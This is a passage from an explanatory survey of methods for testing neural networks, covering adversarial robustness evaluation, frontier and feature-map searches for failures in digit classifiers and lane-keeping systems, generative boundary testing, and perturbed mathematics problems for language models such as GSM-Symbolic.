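| DeepXplore | Pixels, by patches and lighting | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
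| DLFuzz | Pixels, by faint noise | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | Latent vector | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative model | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | Curves that describe the digit | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | Not tested |

A count of failures can be misleading, as it was for Sinvad's house numbers. People could read most of them, but rarely as the intended 5. One looked like a 1, so if the classifier also answered 1, the tool recorded a failure even though the classifier was right. With disputed images excluded, people confirmed at most about six of the 100 as real errors. DLFuzz adds only faint noise, yet it also kept the label in just half of its valid house numbers, perhaps because the original images are small and hard to read. The figures for photographs are based on very few images.

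Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic filters. Each trains a network to reconstruct the classifier's training images and rejects any new image that the network reconstructs badly. The filters agreed with people on 78% of the images. They rejected most of DeepXplore's digits, which people could read, because the backgrounds were not perfectly black. They also accepted every photograph, including some from Sinvad that people saw as incoherent patchworks. These filters are out-of-distribution detectors, so they don't check whether an image has a meaning or whether its label is right.

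False failures probably become a larger share of the results as models improve, because the search has to go further to find any error. This would explain why the well-trained lane-keeping system described earlier failed almost exclusively on roads that broke the design guidelines.

### Changed answers that hide errors

The assumption that a small change preserves the label can also hide errors. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that make people see a different digit but leave the model's answer unchanged. A tester who assumes the label has not changed will count the model's wrong answer as a pass.

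Their program took a digit, found the closest image of a different digit after trying small rotations and shifts, and used that image to decide which pixels to change in the original. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Each pixel could change by up to 0.4, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Most judges agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

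Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model with a certificate, here a proof that for 87% of the test digits no change of this size could move the model from its correct answer. On the program's 100 images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same even on images where the right answer had changed.

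Training a model to resist small changes made this problem worse. With a limit of 0.3, the program changed the digit that people saw in 21 of its 100 images. An ordinary network gave the same label as people for a third of these, and a network trained on PGD examples did so for none. The sample is small, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same tendency when they trained models against increasingly large changes.

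An ideal measure of distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. It would place any two images of the same digit closer together than any two images of different digits, so a tester with one labelled example of each digit could label every new image by finding the nearest example. In practice, testers choose a distance limit small enough that the label should rarely change, and people can check a sample of the results.

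### False passes

Anyone can check a reported failure by looking at the image, but a false pass is harder to notice because the search returns no image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common false passes were among published defences, which are methods meant to make models resist adversarial examples.

A defence such as rounding can prevent PGD from finding an error without removing the error. Suppose the two-input classifier above first rounds each input to the nearest 0.05. A tiny change to (0.6, 0.5) now has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. But rounding does not change (0.45, 0.65), which the classifier still gets wrong.

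Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient. To get around it, they run the model as usual, rounding included, but compute the gradient as if the rounding step passed its input through unchanged. In the example, this gives the original direction, which leads to the error. Other defences transform the input at random, which makes each gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Defences that run a long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode, so the attacker has to rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

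They applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the limits that the defences' creators had set. The six fell to accuracies between 0% and 9% when tested without the adversarial training that some of them added. Mądry and colleagues' method of training a model on PGD examples did not rely on obfuscated gradients and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

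Athalye and colleagues also described five signs of a failing search:

- A single step finds more errors than many steps.
- A search without gradients does better than one with them.
- A search with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses.
- A larger limit does not lead to more errors.

Some researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned that a defence can show none of them and still score well because its gradients are obfuscated.

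### A standard set of attacks

When developers choose the attack on their own defence, a weak attack produces a better score. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of image classifiers that tests every model with the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and needs only the model's outputs, so obfuscated gradients do not affect it.

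The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones. An image counts as a failure if any attack succeeds, and the share that survives all four is the model's measured robust accuracy. This is an upper bound on the true figure, because an untried attack may cause further errors. Computing the true figure exactly is infeasible for large networks.

RobustBench limits the change per pixel to 8/255 of the brightness range for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Its creators chose these limits so that the right answer should stay the same. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case where a larger change, 16/255, made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain.

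The ranking also excludes three kinds of model that standard attacks handle badly: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that behave randomly, and those that run an optimisation procedure for each input. These exclusions make the scores more dependable but leave those models without a standard test.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for a model that satisfies these rules. One defence's developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. Square Attack had found many errors that the gradient attacks missed, which is one of the five warning signs. Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now gives a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished.

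### How dependable the tests are now

AutoAttack is still the usual choice. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it as RobustBench's standard tool. The review in *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models and obtained lower scores in all but one case, often by more than ten points. But later researchers found further overestimates of robustness, including some in a well-established training method that obfuscates gradients under particular settings. The review calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Position*, where they describe robustness to small changes as still largely unsolved and say that many evaluations of defences lack rigour.

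Some false passes come from the attack software. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same computing budget. For every size of change, they recorded how many images a model still classified correctly, then combined the lowest results across all attacks into a best-known curve. An attack that matches this curve everywhere has an optimality of 100%. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD, reached 90.9%, while another library's version reached 26%. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A tester using the weaker version could record many false passes even if no defence obfuscated the gradients. Because the best-known curve reflects only the attacks they tried, even an optimality of 100% does not rule out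 further errors.

Test settings still vary between papers, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that PGD scores are particularly sensitive to them. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saves computing time by leaving out FAB, cutting the steps from 100 to 40 and testing only a quarter of the images. It argues that the search often succeeds on vulnerable images in fewer than the default 100 steps, and that extra steps make little difference for the others. These changes are reasonable when comparing models under identical settings, as the paper does. But testing only 2,500 images, a quarter of CIFAR-10's test set, gives a score near 60% a margin of error of about two points either way, and any errors that the shorter search misses would make the model look more robust than it is.

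## How are the edge and the interior of the reliable region traced?

The generators described above produce individual failures, but a map also has to show where each failure lies relative to the inputs the model handles correctly. Some tools look for the edge of the reliable region, where a small change turns a right answer into a wrong one. Others divide the inputs into a grid by properties such as stroke width and look for the worst failure in every cell, including cells well inside the region.

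### Finding the edge with pairs of inputs

Riccio and Tonella built DeepJanus to find a model's frontier, where it gets one of two similar inputs right and the other wrong. ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted driving, calls for developers to identify unsafe situations and show that they are sufficiently implausible. Riccio and Tonella turn this into a quality test, which a model passes if its frontier lies outside the validity domain, so that it starts to fail only on inputs it doesn't have to handle.

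DeepJanus searches with pairs from the start. Each pair begins as two copies of a seed that the model handles correctly, with a small random change to one copy. The change moves one of the points that define a digit's curves or a road's centre line. The program rejects impossible results, such as a road that crosses itself. It then changes the pairs over many generations and selects the best ones each time.

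To select them, it needs a behaviour score e for each input, positive when the model behaves correctly and negative when it doesn't. For digits, e is the model's confidence in the right label minus its highest confidence in any other label. For a self-driving car, e is half the width of the lane minus the car's greatest distance from the middle of the lane during the drive, so e is negative if the car's centre leaves the lane.

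One of the two fitness functions brings pairs to the frontier. For a pair with members m₁ and m₂, the search minimises

f₂ = e(m₁) · e(m₂) if the product is positive, and −1 otherwise.

Suppose a classifier gets both versions of a 5 right, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, whose product is 0.30. A change that reduces the second score to 0.1 lowers the product to 0.06, so the search ranks the new pair above the old one. If another change takes the second score to −0.2, the pair straddles the frontier and f₂ is −1. A second score of −0.9 would also give −1, so distorting the digit further does not improve f₂.

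The other fitness function spreads the pairs out and keeps their members similar. The search maximises

f₁ = (distance to the nearest pair in the archive) − k · (distance between m₁ and m₂).

The archive is the collection of frontier pairs found so far, and k is a weight, set to 0.1 for digits and 0.01 for roads. For example, a pair of digits 2 units apart scores 5.8 if the nearest archived pair is 6 units away, but only 0.8 if it is 1 unit away. In preliminary runs without the spread term, the search got stuck and covered only a tiny part of the frontier.

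A new frontier pair enters the archive if it is further from every archived pair than a threshold, which Riccio and Tonella set at 4 for digits and 35 for roads. Otherwise it is compared with the nearest archived pair, and the one whose members are closer together stays. A lower threshold gives a more detailed frontier with more pairs, so the number of pairs depends on the tester's setting and is not a count of the model's faults.

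### Whether the frontier reaches valid inputs

Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus on two digit classifiers with the same architecture and training images. One classified 99.11% of ordinary test digits correctly. The other was trained for the same number of passes through the data but with a learning rate a thousand times smaller, so it learned less and reached only 84.34%. They took 90 misclassified frontier images from each classifier, nine for every digit, showed each image to one person on a crowdsourcing site, and asked what digit they saw.

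People recognised the intended digit in 69 of the 90 images that the better classifier got wrong, and in 82 of the 90 that the poorer one got wrong. When they recognised the digit, they were also less confident on the better classifier's images, averaging 0.46 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.52 on the poorer classifier's.

The difference is in the expected direction, and chance alone would rarely produce it (p = 0.014). But both classifiers fail Riccio and Tonella's own test. Even for the classifier with 99.11% accuracy, 77% of the sampled frontier errors were on digits that a person could read, although often with some hesitation. The poorer classifier makes nearly 18 times as many errors on ordinary test digits, but its share of readable digits was 91%, so these shares are a poor guide to how often each classifier errs.

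The lane-keeping systems differed much more. The poorer one had trained on a single wavy road, and the better one had also trained on 30 varied roads. Riccio and Tonella counted a road as valid if its tightest bend had a radius of at least 47 feet, the minimum American guidelines recommend at 15 miles per hour. Of the frontier roads, 56 of 229 were valid for the poorer system and only 1 of 142 for the better one. The tightest bend on that one road exceeded the minimum radius by less than five inches.

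A slightly looser limit on bends would probably not change this result, because the tightest bends on the better system's invalid roads averaged only 37 feet in radius. But all the roads were flat, dry, clearly marked and free of traffic, with good visibility. The result therefore applies only to the shape of the road, at one speed and in one simulator, and doesn't show how the better system would cope with rain or a faded line.

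Other people compared pairs of frontier inputs, one from each system. Both judges found the poorer classifier's digit easier to read in 77 comparisons and the better one's in 4, and they disagreed in 19. For roads, the figures were 79, 9 and 12. A developer could therefore often tell which of two models is better by looking at the inputs each gets wrong. Test accuracy already ranks the digit classifiers, so the frontier is more useful for showing which shapes cause errors.

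### The radius of the frontier

Riccio and Tonella also wanted a single number for the size of the region inside the frontier. They chose a reference input Ω that any adequate model should handle, and defined the radius of a set S of frontier inputs as their average distance from it:

radius(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ dist(m, Ω), summed over the inputs m in S.

The inner radius uses the member of each pair that the model gets right, and the outer radius uses the member that it gets wrong. For digits, the reference was a character from a computer font that resembles handwriting, and distance was Euclidean, calculated between the two images' pixels. For roads, the reference was a straight road, and distance was the amount of editing needed to turn one road's sequence of points and angles into the other's.

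| System | Inner radius | Outer radius |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, better classifier | 10.575 | 10.597 |
| Digits, poorer classifier | 10.284 | 10.328 |
| Roads, better system | 55.968 | 57.236 |
| Roads, poorer system | 52.853 | 55.565 |

The better system has the larger radius in every case. The difference for digits is small (less than 3%) but statistically clear, because the radius varied little over ten runs. The difference in outer radius for roads could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

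Most of each digit radius measures the mismatch between people's handwriting and the computer font used as the reference, which has nothing to do with the model. DLFuzz, which adds faint noise to images, started from the same seeds, and its misclassified digits were 9.9 to 10.0 units from the reference. Faint noise barely changes an image, so the seeds must already have been about that far away.

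The radius is therefore insensitive to how far an input can change before the model fails, which is what a tester wants to know. Suppose each seed lies 9.9 units from the reference and DeepJanus moves it at right angles to the line between them. By Pythagoras, the outer radii of 10.597 and 10.328 then correspond to movements of about 3.8 and 2.9 units. On this rough calculation, the better classifier tolerated changes about 30% larger, although its radius was less than 3% larger. Measuring the distance from each seed would have shown the difference in tolerance directly.

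Riccio and Tonella tried other reference inputs and reached the same conclusions about which system was better, so the ranking may be fairly robust. But the radius itself is meaningful only relative to the chosen reference and distance measure, so radii for digits cannot be compared with radii for roads.

### Filling in the interior

A frontier search finds where a model begins to fail, but DeepJanus doesn't describe its pairs by properties such as stroke width or slant, and it may leave whole areas unexplored. A grid search addresses both problems by giving each combination of properties its own cell and looking for a failure in each.

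The usual algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune designed for problems such as building robots (*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, 2015). An engineer might want the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight instead of the fastest overall. The engineer chooses the properties, divides each into intervals, and defines a performance measure. Each combination of intervals is a cell. MAP-Elites generates some random robots and puts each in the cell for its height and weight. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, makes a changed copy of the robot there, measures the copy, and puts it in the cell that matches. If that cell already has a robot, MAP-Elites keeps only the better performer.

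Testers reverse the meaning of performance by scoring an input higher the worse the model does on it. The finished grid is a feature map that holds the worst failure found in each cell. A later section covers how researchers have since used the same idea on language models.

The algorithm has to search indirectly because the tester cannot directly construct an input with given properties and a high chance of failure. Many inputs fall into the same cell, and the tester learns which cell an input belongs to only after building and measuring it. Mouret and Clune note that exhaustive search would be enough if it were easy to move directly from one cell to the next.

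Searching all the cells together also improves the results in each one. In an experiment with small neural networks, Mouret and Clune found that the best occupant of a cell usually descended from an occupant of a nearby cell, but its full line of ancestors often spanned much of the map. A search confined to one cell would miss these intermediate steps. MAP-Elites beat random sampling and two other search algorithms on every measure in this experiment, including the performance of the single best network. However, Mouret and Clune described the paper as a preliminary draft and said they would redo the experiments.

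### One update of a small map

The following invented map divides images of the digit 5 by stroke thickness and slant. Each cell shows the lowest behaviour score found there, so a negative number means an error.

| | Leaning left | Upright | Leaning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | −0.20 | 0.10 | empty |
| Medium | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Bold | 0.15 | −0.05 | empty |

Seven of the nine cells are filled, and two of them contain errors. MAP-Elites picks a filled cell at random, in this case the middle one. It copies the 5 stored there and moves one of the points that define the copy's curves. The new 5 is thinner but still upright, so it belongs in the middle cell of the top row. The classifier gives it a confidence of 0.35 for the label 5 and 0.50 for 3, so its score is −0.15.

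The image already in the cell has a score of 0.10. The classifier does worse on the new image, so the new image replaces the old one, and the map now has three cells with errors. The parent stays in its own cell in the middle. If the new image had scored 0.20, the program would have discarded it. If it had been thin and leaning right, the program would have kept it whatever its score, because the cell for such images was empty.

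The cells of this map contain much less information than those of the rotation and brightness grid in the first section, where each number was an error rate over 1,000 scans. Here, −0.15 means only that at least one thin, upright 5 causes an error, and 0.60 means only that the search has not yet found a medium, upright 5 that does. Further searching can lower a number but never raise it.

An empty cell is ambiguous too. According to Mouret and Clune, either no input with those properties exists or the search failed to produce one. They define coverage as the share of fillable cells that a run fills. In failure testing, high coverage does not show that the search found failures, because a cell counts as filled even if it holds a digit that the classifier reads easily.

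### DeepHyperion's feature maps

*DEEPHYPERION* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) applied MAP-Elites to testing neural networks. Its tool, DeepHyperion, uses the same behaviour scores as DeepJanus and makes the same kinds of changes to digits and roads.

To choose the axes, three of the researchers looked at ordinary handwritten digits, agreed on the properties that seemed to matter, and rated 630 images on them. They then looked for a formula to measure each property automatically. A count of light pixels correlated fairly well with their boldness ratings (0.67), and a measure of the gaps between strokes correlated closely with their discontinuity ratings (0.90). A formula for slant did less well (0.43). They dropped smoothness because they often disagreed about it themselves and the best formula had a correlation of only 0.05. An important property can therefore be missing from the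 map because nobody can measure it.

The tests used a lane-keeping system and a digit classifier with 99.8% accuracy. The digit tests started from images of the digit 5. Each tool had one hour for digits and ten hours for driving, because every road requires a simulated drive. Each map had two axes with up to 25 intervals each, giving at most 625 cells.

For digits, DeepHyperion found errors in more than 100 cells on every map. On the map of slant and boldness, it found errors in over 250 more cells than the next best tool. For driving, it found errors in an average of about 10 to 53 cells, depending on the axes. On the map where it averaged 53, DeepJanus found errors in about 5.

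The total number of failures found differs even more. DeepHyperion found between 1,163 and 7,292 misclassified digits per run, depending on the axes, while DLFuzz found 111 and DeepJanus 43. On roads, DeepHyperion found between 140 and 213 failures, while DeepJanus found about 5.

These comparisons favour DeepHyperion in some ways. It searched the same grids that the researchers used for scoring, while the other tools did not. DeepJanus also keeps only pairs that differ enough from those in its archive, so its 43 digits are a selection. Still, comparing the number of cells is fairer than comparing total failures, since thousands of similar failures in one cell add only one to the cell count. The results make it likely that frontier searches and noise-based tools miss large parts of such maps.

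Nobody checked whether people could still read DeepHyperion's misclassified digits. Zohdinasab and colleagues report that bold 5s often cause errors when part of the figure closes into a circle, and that such figures can be considered a 6 or a 9. The classifier may therefore have been right in some of those cases. DeepJanus changes digits in the same way, and people misread 21 of the 90 images it produced for the better classifier.

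### Cells where most inputs fail

Zohdinasab and colleagues also calculated a failure probability for each cell, the share of inputs generated there that caused a failure. They highlighted a cell if this share was above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 65%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a cell in which every input failed would need at least eight inputs to qualify. Thin, left-leaning digits qualified, for example.

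This probability depends on how the search works, so it should not be read as an error rate. DeepHyperion makes new inputs by changing the worst ones found so far, so most of them start close to a failure. Thin, left-leaning 5s from real handwriting might fail much less often. The highlighted cells are good places to collect more data, but their percentages cannot be used to set the reliable region.

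The choice of axes also matters. On roads, the clearest failure regions appeared on two maps that paired the car's average position in its lane with either the variation in steering angle or the sharpness of the tightest bend. The map that used only the number of turns and the sharpness of the tightest bend had no such region. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that measures of the car's behaviour may be more useful for describing when failures occur.

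But a car fails in these tests by leaving its lane, so its position in the lane nearly measures the failure itself. An engineer can use the map of lane position to recognise a drive that is going wrong. Deciding in advance which roads the car may use requires properties of the road, and the map of turns and bends was inconclusive.

Adding more properties might help. Zohdinasab and colleagues used only two axes to keep the maps readable, although the algorithm can handle more. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) identifies the division into cells as the main difficulty of MAP-Elites. The right division depends on the problem and is particularly hard to choose when there are many features or their limits are unknown. DeepHyperion does not need to know the limits in advance because it extends its map whenever an input falls outside it.

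A well-filled map can also be less varied than it looks. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the best solutions in different cells are likely to have much in common and so come from a small part of the search space. If this holds for failures, digits spread widely over slant and boldness may all have nearly the same flaw in their curves. Vassiliades and Mouret treat the similarity as an advantage because a search can use it to fill the map with fewer trials. For a tester, it is a reason to look at the inputs before counting 100 cells as 100 separate faults.

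### Reaching the edge in photographs

DeepJanus and DeepHyperion cannot test ordinary photographs, because photographs have no editable description like the curves of a digit. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) avoid this limitation with Mimicry, a tool that uses a generative model to produce the images.

The generative model is a StyleGAN, which was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish its images from real ones. It builds each image from a code with several layers. The early layers mostly control overall shape and perspective, the middle ones texture and finer structure, and the last ones colour. Mixing the codes of a blue car and a white truck only in the early layers should therefore change the car's shape more than its colour.

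Mimicry starts with a generated image that the classifier labels correctly, such as a 5, and checks which label the classifier considers next most likely. If this is 6, it generates a 6 and mixes the two codes:

w′ = κ · w₀ + (1 − κ) · w₁.

Here w₀ is the code for the 5 and w₁ the code for the 6. Each layer has its own weight κ, where 1 keeps the 5 and 0 takes the 6. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to bring the classifier's confidence in the two labels, p₁ and p₂, as close together as possible. It does this by minimising

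|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂).

When the classifier's confidences in two labels are 0.90 and 0.06, the ratio of their difference to their sum is 0.875. When they are 0.48 and 0.46, the ratio is about 0.02, and the image lies almost on the boundary between the labels. A second objective favours new combinations of weights. The search needs only the classifier's outputs. The target label can change if another boundary turns out to be closer.

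Weißl and colleagues tested Mimicry on five image datasets, from handwritten digits to ten classes from ImageNet. They compared it with Sinvad, which makes random changes to a latent vector, and with DeepJanus where possible. Each tool could query the classifier up to 15,000 times per boundary image. Mimicry's images were closest to the boundary on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every comparison except with Sinvad on handwritten digits.

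Mimicry also stayed closer to the class the tester asked about. On ImageNet, the original label dropped out of the classifier's two most likely labels for 7% of Mimicry's images and 59% of Sinvad's. On house numbers, the figures were 1% for Mimicry, 23% for Sinvad and 28% for DeepJanus.

Mimicry's extra precision takes more time. For 15,000 queries on handwritten digits, Mimicry took 79 seconds, while Sinvad and DeepJanus took 3 to 4 seconds. On ImageNet, Mimicry took almost seven minutes and Sinvad took eight seconds.

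About 20 people per collection then looked at ten images from each tool and selected the classes they recognised. In the table, the first figure is how often they recognised any class, and the second is how often they recognised the original class.

| Images | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97% / 46% | 79% / 36% | 83% / 69% |
| Clothing | 94% / 42% | 76% / 27% | 82% / 27% |
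| House numbers | 87% / 24% | 67% / 13% | 79% / 33% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 80% / 47% | 59% / 26% | Not tested |
| ImageNet photographs | 71% / 19% | 71% / 24% | Not tested |

Mimicry's images were usually the most recognisable, but its second figures are low. The low figures matter because the boundary between two labels differs from the frontier. A classifier should be uncertain about an image halfway between a 5 and a 6, and people were uncertain too, seeing the original digit in 46% of cases and the target digit in 42%. If the digit has really become a 6, a classifier that changes its answer to 6 is correct. Mimicry finds where a classifier changes its answer, but someone still has to decide whether the change is wrong.

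That is hardest for the photographs. On ImageNet, people recognised the original or the target class in at most 25% of cases, so in at least 46% they saw only some other class. Weißl and colleagues describe producing clear boundary images for high-resolution collections as an open challenge. Mimicry extends boundary search to photographs, but on ImageNet it doesn't yet produce many images that a tester could confidently count as failures.

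### Restricting the generator

One way to get more recognisable images is to keep the generative model close to what it usually produces. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied how this affects the failures that a Mimicry-style search finds. They used a method called truncation, which pulls each code w towards the average code w̄:

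w′ = w̄ + ψ · (w − w̄).

At ψ = 1, the code stays as it is. At ψ = 0.6, the code keeps 60% of its distance from the average, so a number whose value is 3 and whose average is 1 becomes 2.2. Lower values of ψ usually give more realistic images, but the images also become more alike.

For each setting, the researchers collected 25 pairs of images, with the classifier's answer changing between the two images in each pair. Two people then judged whether each misclassified image was still a valid example of its original class. Variety is the average difference between the valid images, measured using a neural network's internal features. Yield is the number of valid failures per 100 seeds, which are random starting codes. *Latent Regularization* calls yield the fault rate and defines it differently in the text, but its figures match this ratio.

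| Setting | Measure | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | Valid, of 25 | 11 | 23 | 13 |
| | Variety | 0.194 | 0.240 | 0.424 |
| | Yield | 2.2 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| ψ = 0.6 | Valid, of 25 | 20 | 24 | 17 |
| | Variety | 0.152 | 0.166 | 0.383 |
| | Yield | 4.4 | 6.1 | 10.7 |
| ψ = 0.5 | Valid, of 25 | 17 | 25 | 16 |
| | Variety | 0.143 | 0.170 | 0.338 |
| | Yield | 3.8 | 4.8 | 13.5 |
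| Adaptive | Valid, of 25 | 15 | 22 | 13 |
| | Variety | 0.252 | 0.214 | 0.421 |
| | Yield | 9.3 | 13.0 | 5.1 |

For handwritten digits, truncation at 0.6 raised the number of valid failures from 11 to 20 and doubled the yield, but reduced variety by about a fifth. Nearly all clothing images were valid without truncation, so truncation mostly made them more alike. For CIFAR-10, the rise from 13 to 17 valid images could easily be chance with so few pairs, although the search needed far fewer seeds to find them.

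The adaptive setting lowers the truncation parameter ψ separately for each seed, and only until the seed gives an acceptable image. This recovers seeds that would otherwise be unusable, and they tend to lie close to a boundary. On handwritten digits, 12 of the 15 valid failures came from recovered seeds. The yield was about four times as high as without truncation, and variety was also higher. But on CIFAR-10, the adaptive setting made almost no difference.

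Merabishvili and colleagues also tried a simpler search that doesn't mix classes. It lowers ψ step by step until the classifier changes its answer. For clothing, this gave 25 valid failures from 93 seeds, a yield of 26.8, with a variety of 0.227. For the other two collections, it did only moderately better than mixing without truncation. In one example, a digit that people could not accept at ψ = 1 became readable at ψ = 0.55, just as the classifier began to misclassify it. So moving towards more typical images can also expose errors.

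No single setting was best for all three collections, and two judges and 25 pairs per setting are too few to confirm the smaller differences. The best setting also depends on what the tester wants to map. Strong truncation suits a search for undeniable errors on fairly typical inputs. It is less suitable for a feature map, because the generator may no longer produce the unusual images that belong in the outer cells, leaving those cells empty even if the model fails there.

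## How are language models mapped?

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and writes a text in reply. This makes it harder to map than an image classifier, partly because a prompt cannot change by a very small amount. PGD can add 0.01 to a pixel, but there is no equivalent small step from the word "more" to the word "less". A tester can still use gradients to find words that may be worth replacing, but has to try the replacements to see their effect.

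Small edits can also change the right answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) measures the size of an edit as 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. In a 100-character mathematics problem, replacing "more" with "less" changes the correct answer but gives a size of only about 0.03. The size rises to 0.33 if the edit instead adds 100 characters of irrelevant story, which leaves the answer the same. RobustBench limits the size of pixel changes so that the correct answer stays the same. A limit on this measure wouldn't ensure that for text, so a tester has to check the meaning separately.

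Judging the replies is also difficult. A request for advice has many acceptable answers, so somebody has to read each reply, and a search may produce thousands. Some researchers avoid this work by testing only problems with a known answer, while others use language models as judges.

### Templates with known answers

The most famous tests with known answers start from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. One problem describes 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. Its template replaces the names and numbers with variables, and the formula total − x − y − z is the oracle.

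Each variable has a permitted range, and extra conditions ensure, for example, that the answer is a whole number. The researchers read ten samples from every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. The benchmark has 50 versions of each problem, for a total of 5,000 questions.

They then made harder versions by adding clauses. In a problem about the cost of a phone call, one added clause might lower the price after 25 minutes and another might give a discount on large bills. They also made a version with an added clause that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

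The table shows the accuracy of four of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing steps seen in training rather than reasoning logically, and that some test problems might have leaked into the training data.

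### Statistical objections

The evidence for the drop in the second column is weaker than it looks, because the original score comes from only 100 questions, compared with 5,000 for the new score. A model with a true accuracy of 88% would usually score between 82% and 94% on 100 questions, so the drop of 5.9 points for Phi-3.5-mini could be luck.

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* made this objection first. Its tests found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new questions and one, Llama3-8B, did better. Pooling seven models from different families gave some evidence of a general decline (p = 0.02 to 0.04 in one-sided tests).

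Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the original score as exact. In an appendix, they accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

The apparent improvement of Llama3-8B may be a mistake in the original table. The table lists 74.6% accuracy on the new questions for both this model and a version trained further to follow instructions, although their scores on the original problems differ by 13 points.

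The critics also objected to the emphasis on how much scores varied between the 50 sets of questions. If a model has a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 should have a standard deviation of about 4 points by chance alone. The reported standard deviation for Gemma2-9b-it was 3 points.

The new numbers also make the arithmetic harder. The template for the toys draws the total from between 100 and 500, while the original total was 62. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% of the time with ranges closer to the original numbers. This 4.5-point gap is most of the drop measured for this model, though the estimate covers only one template.

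Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. They compared each original problem with its own variants, so differences in difficulty between problems no longer affected the result. Eight models, including Phi-3.5-mini and Llama3-8B, showed a significant change. The earlier analysis had missed the change in Phi-3.5-mini.

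The new questions also contain larger numbers overall. After adjusting for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. In five of the eight, the drop was also no longer significant under any of four other layouts of the worked examples in the prompt. New names and numbers therefore had a real effect on some small models, but the causes differed between those models and often included plain arithmetic.

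All 25 models did significantly worse on questions with irrelevant clauses, according to the ICLR Blogposts analysis. The drops are far too large to be due to chance, so any doubt about this result has to concern the questions themselves.

### Whether the drops persist

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, repeated the test of irrelevant clauses with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were never published, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, which gave 945 usable questions. Accuracy fell about as far as in 2024. But when GPT-5.5 checked whether each clause was irrelevant, it accepted only 117. On those, accuracy fell by at most two points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

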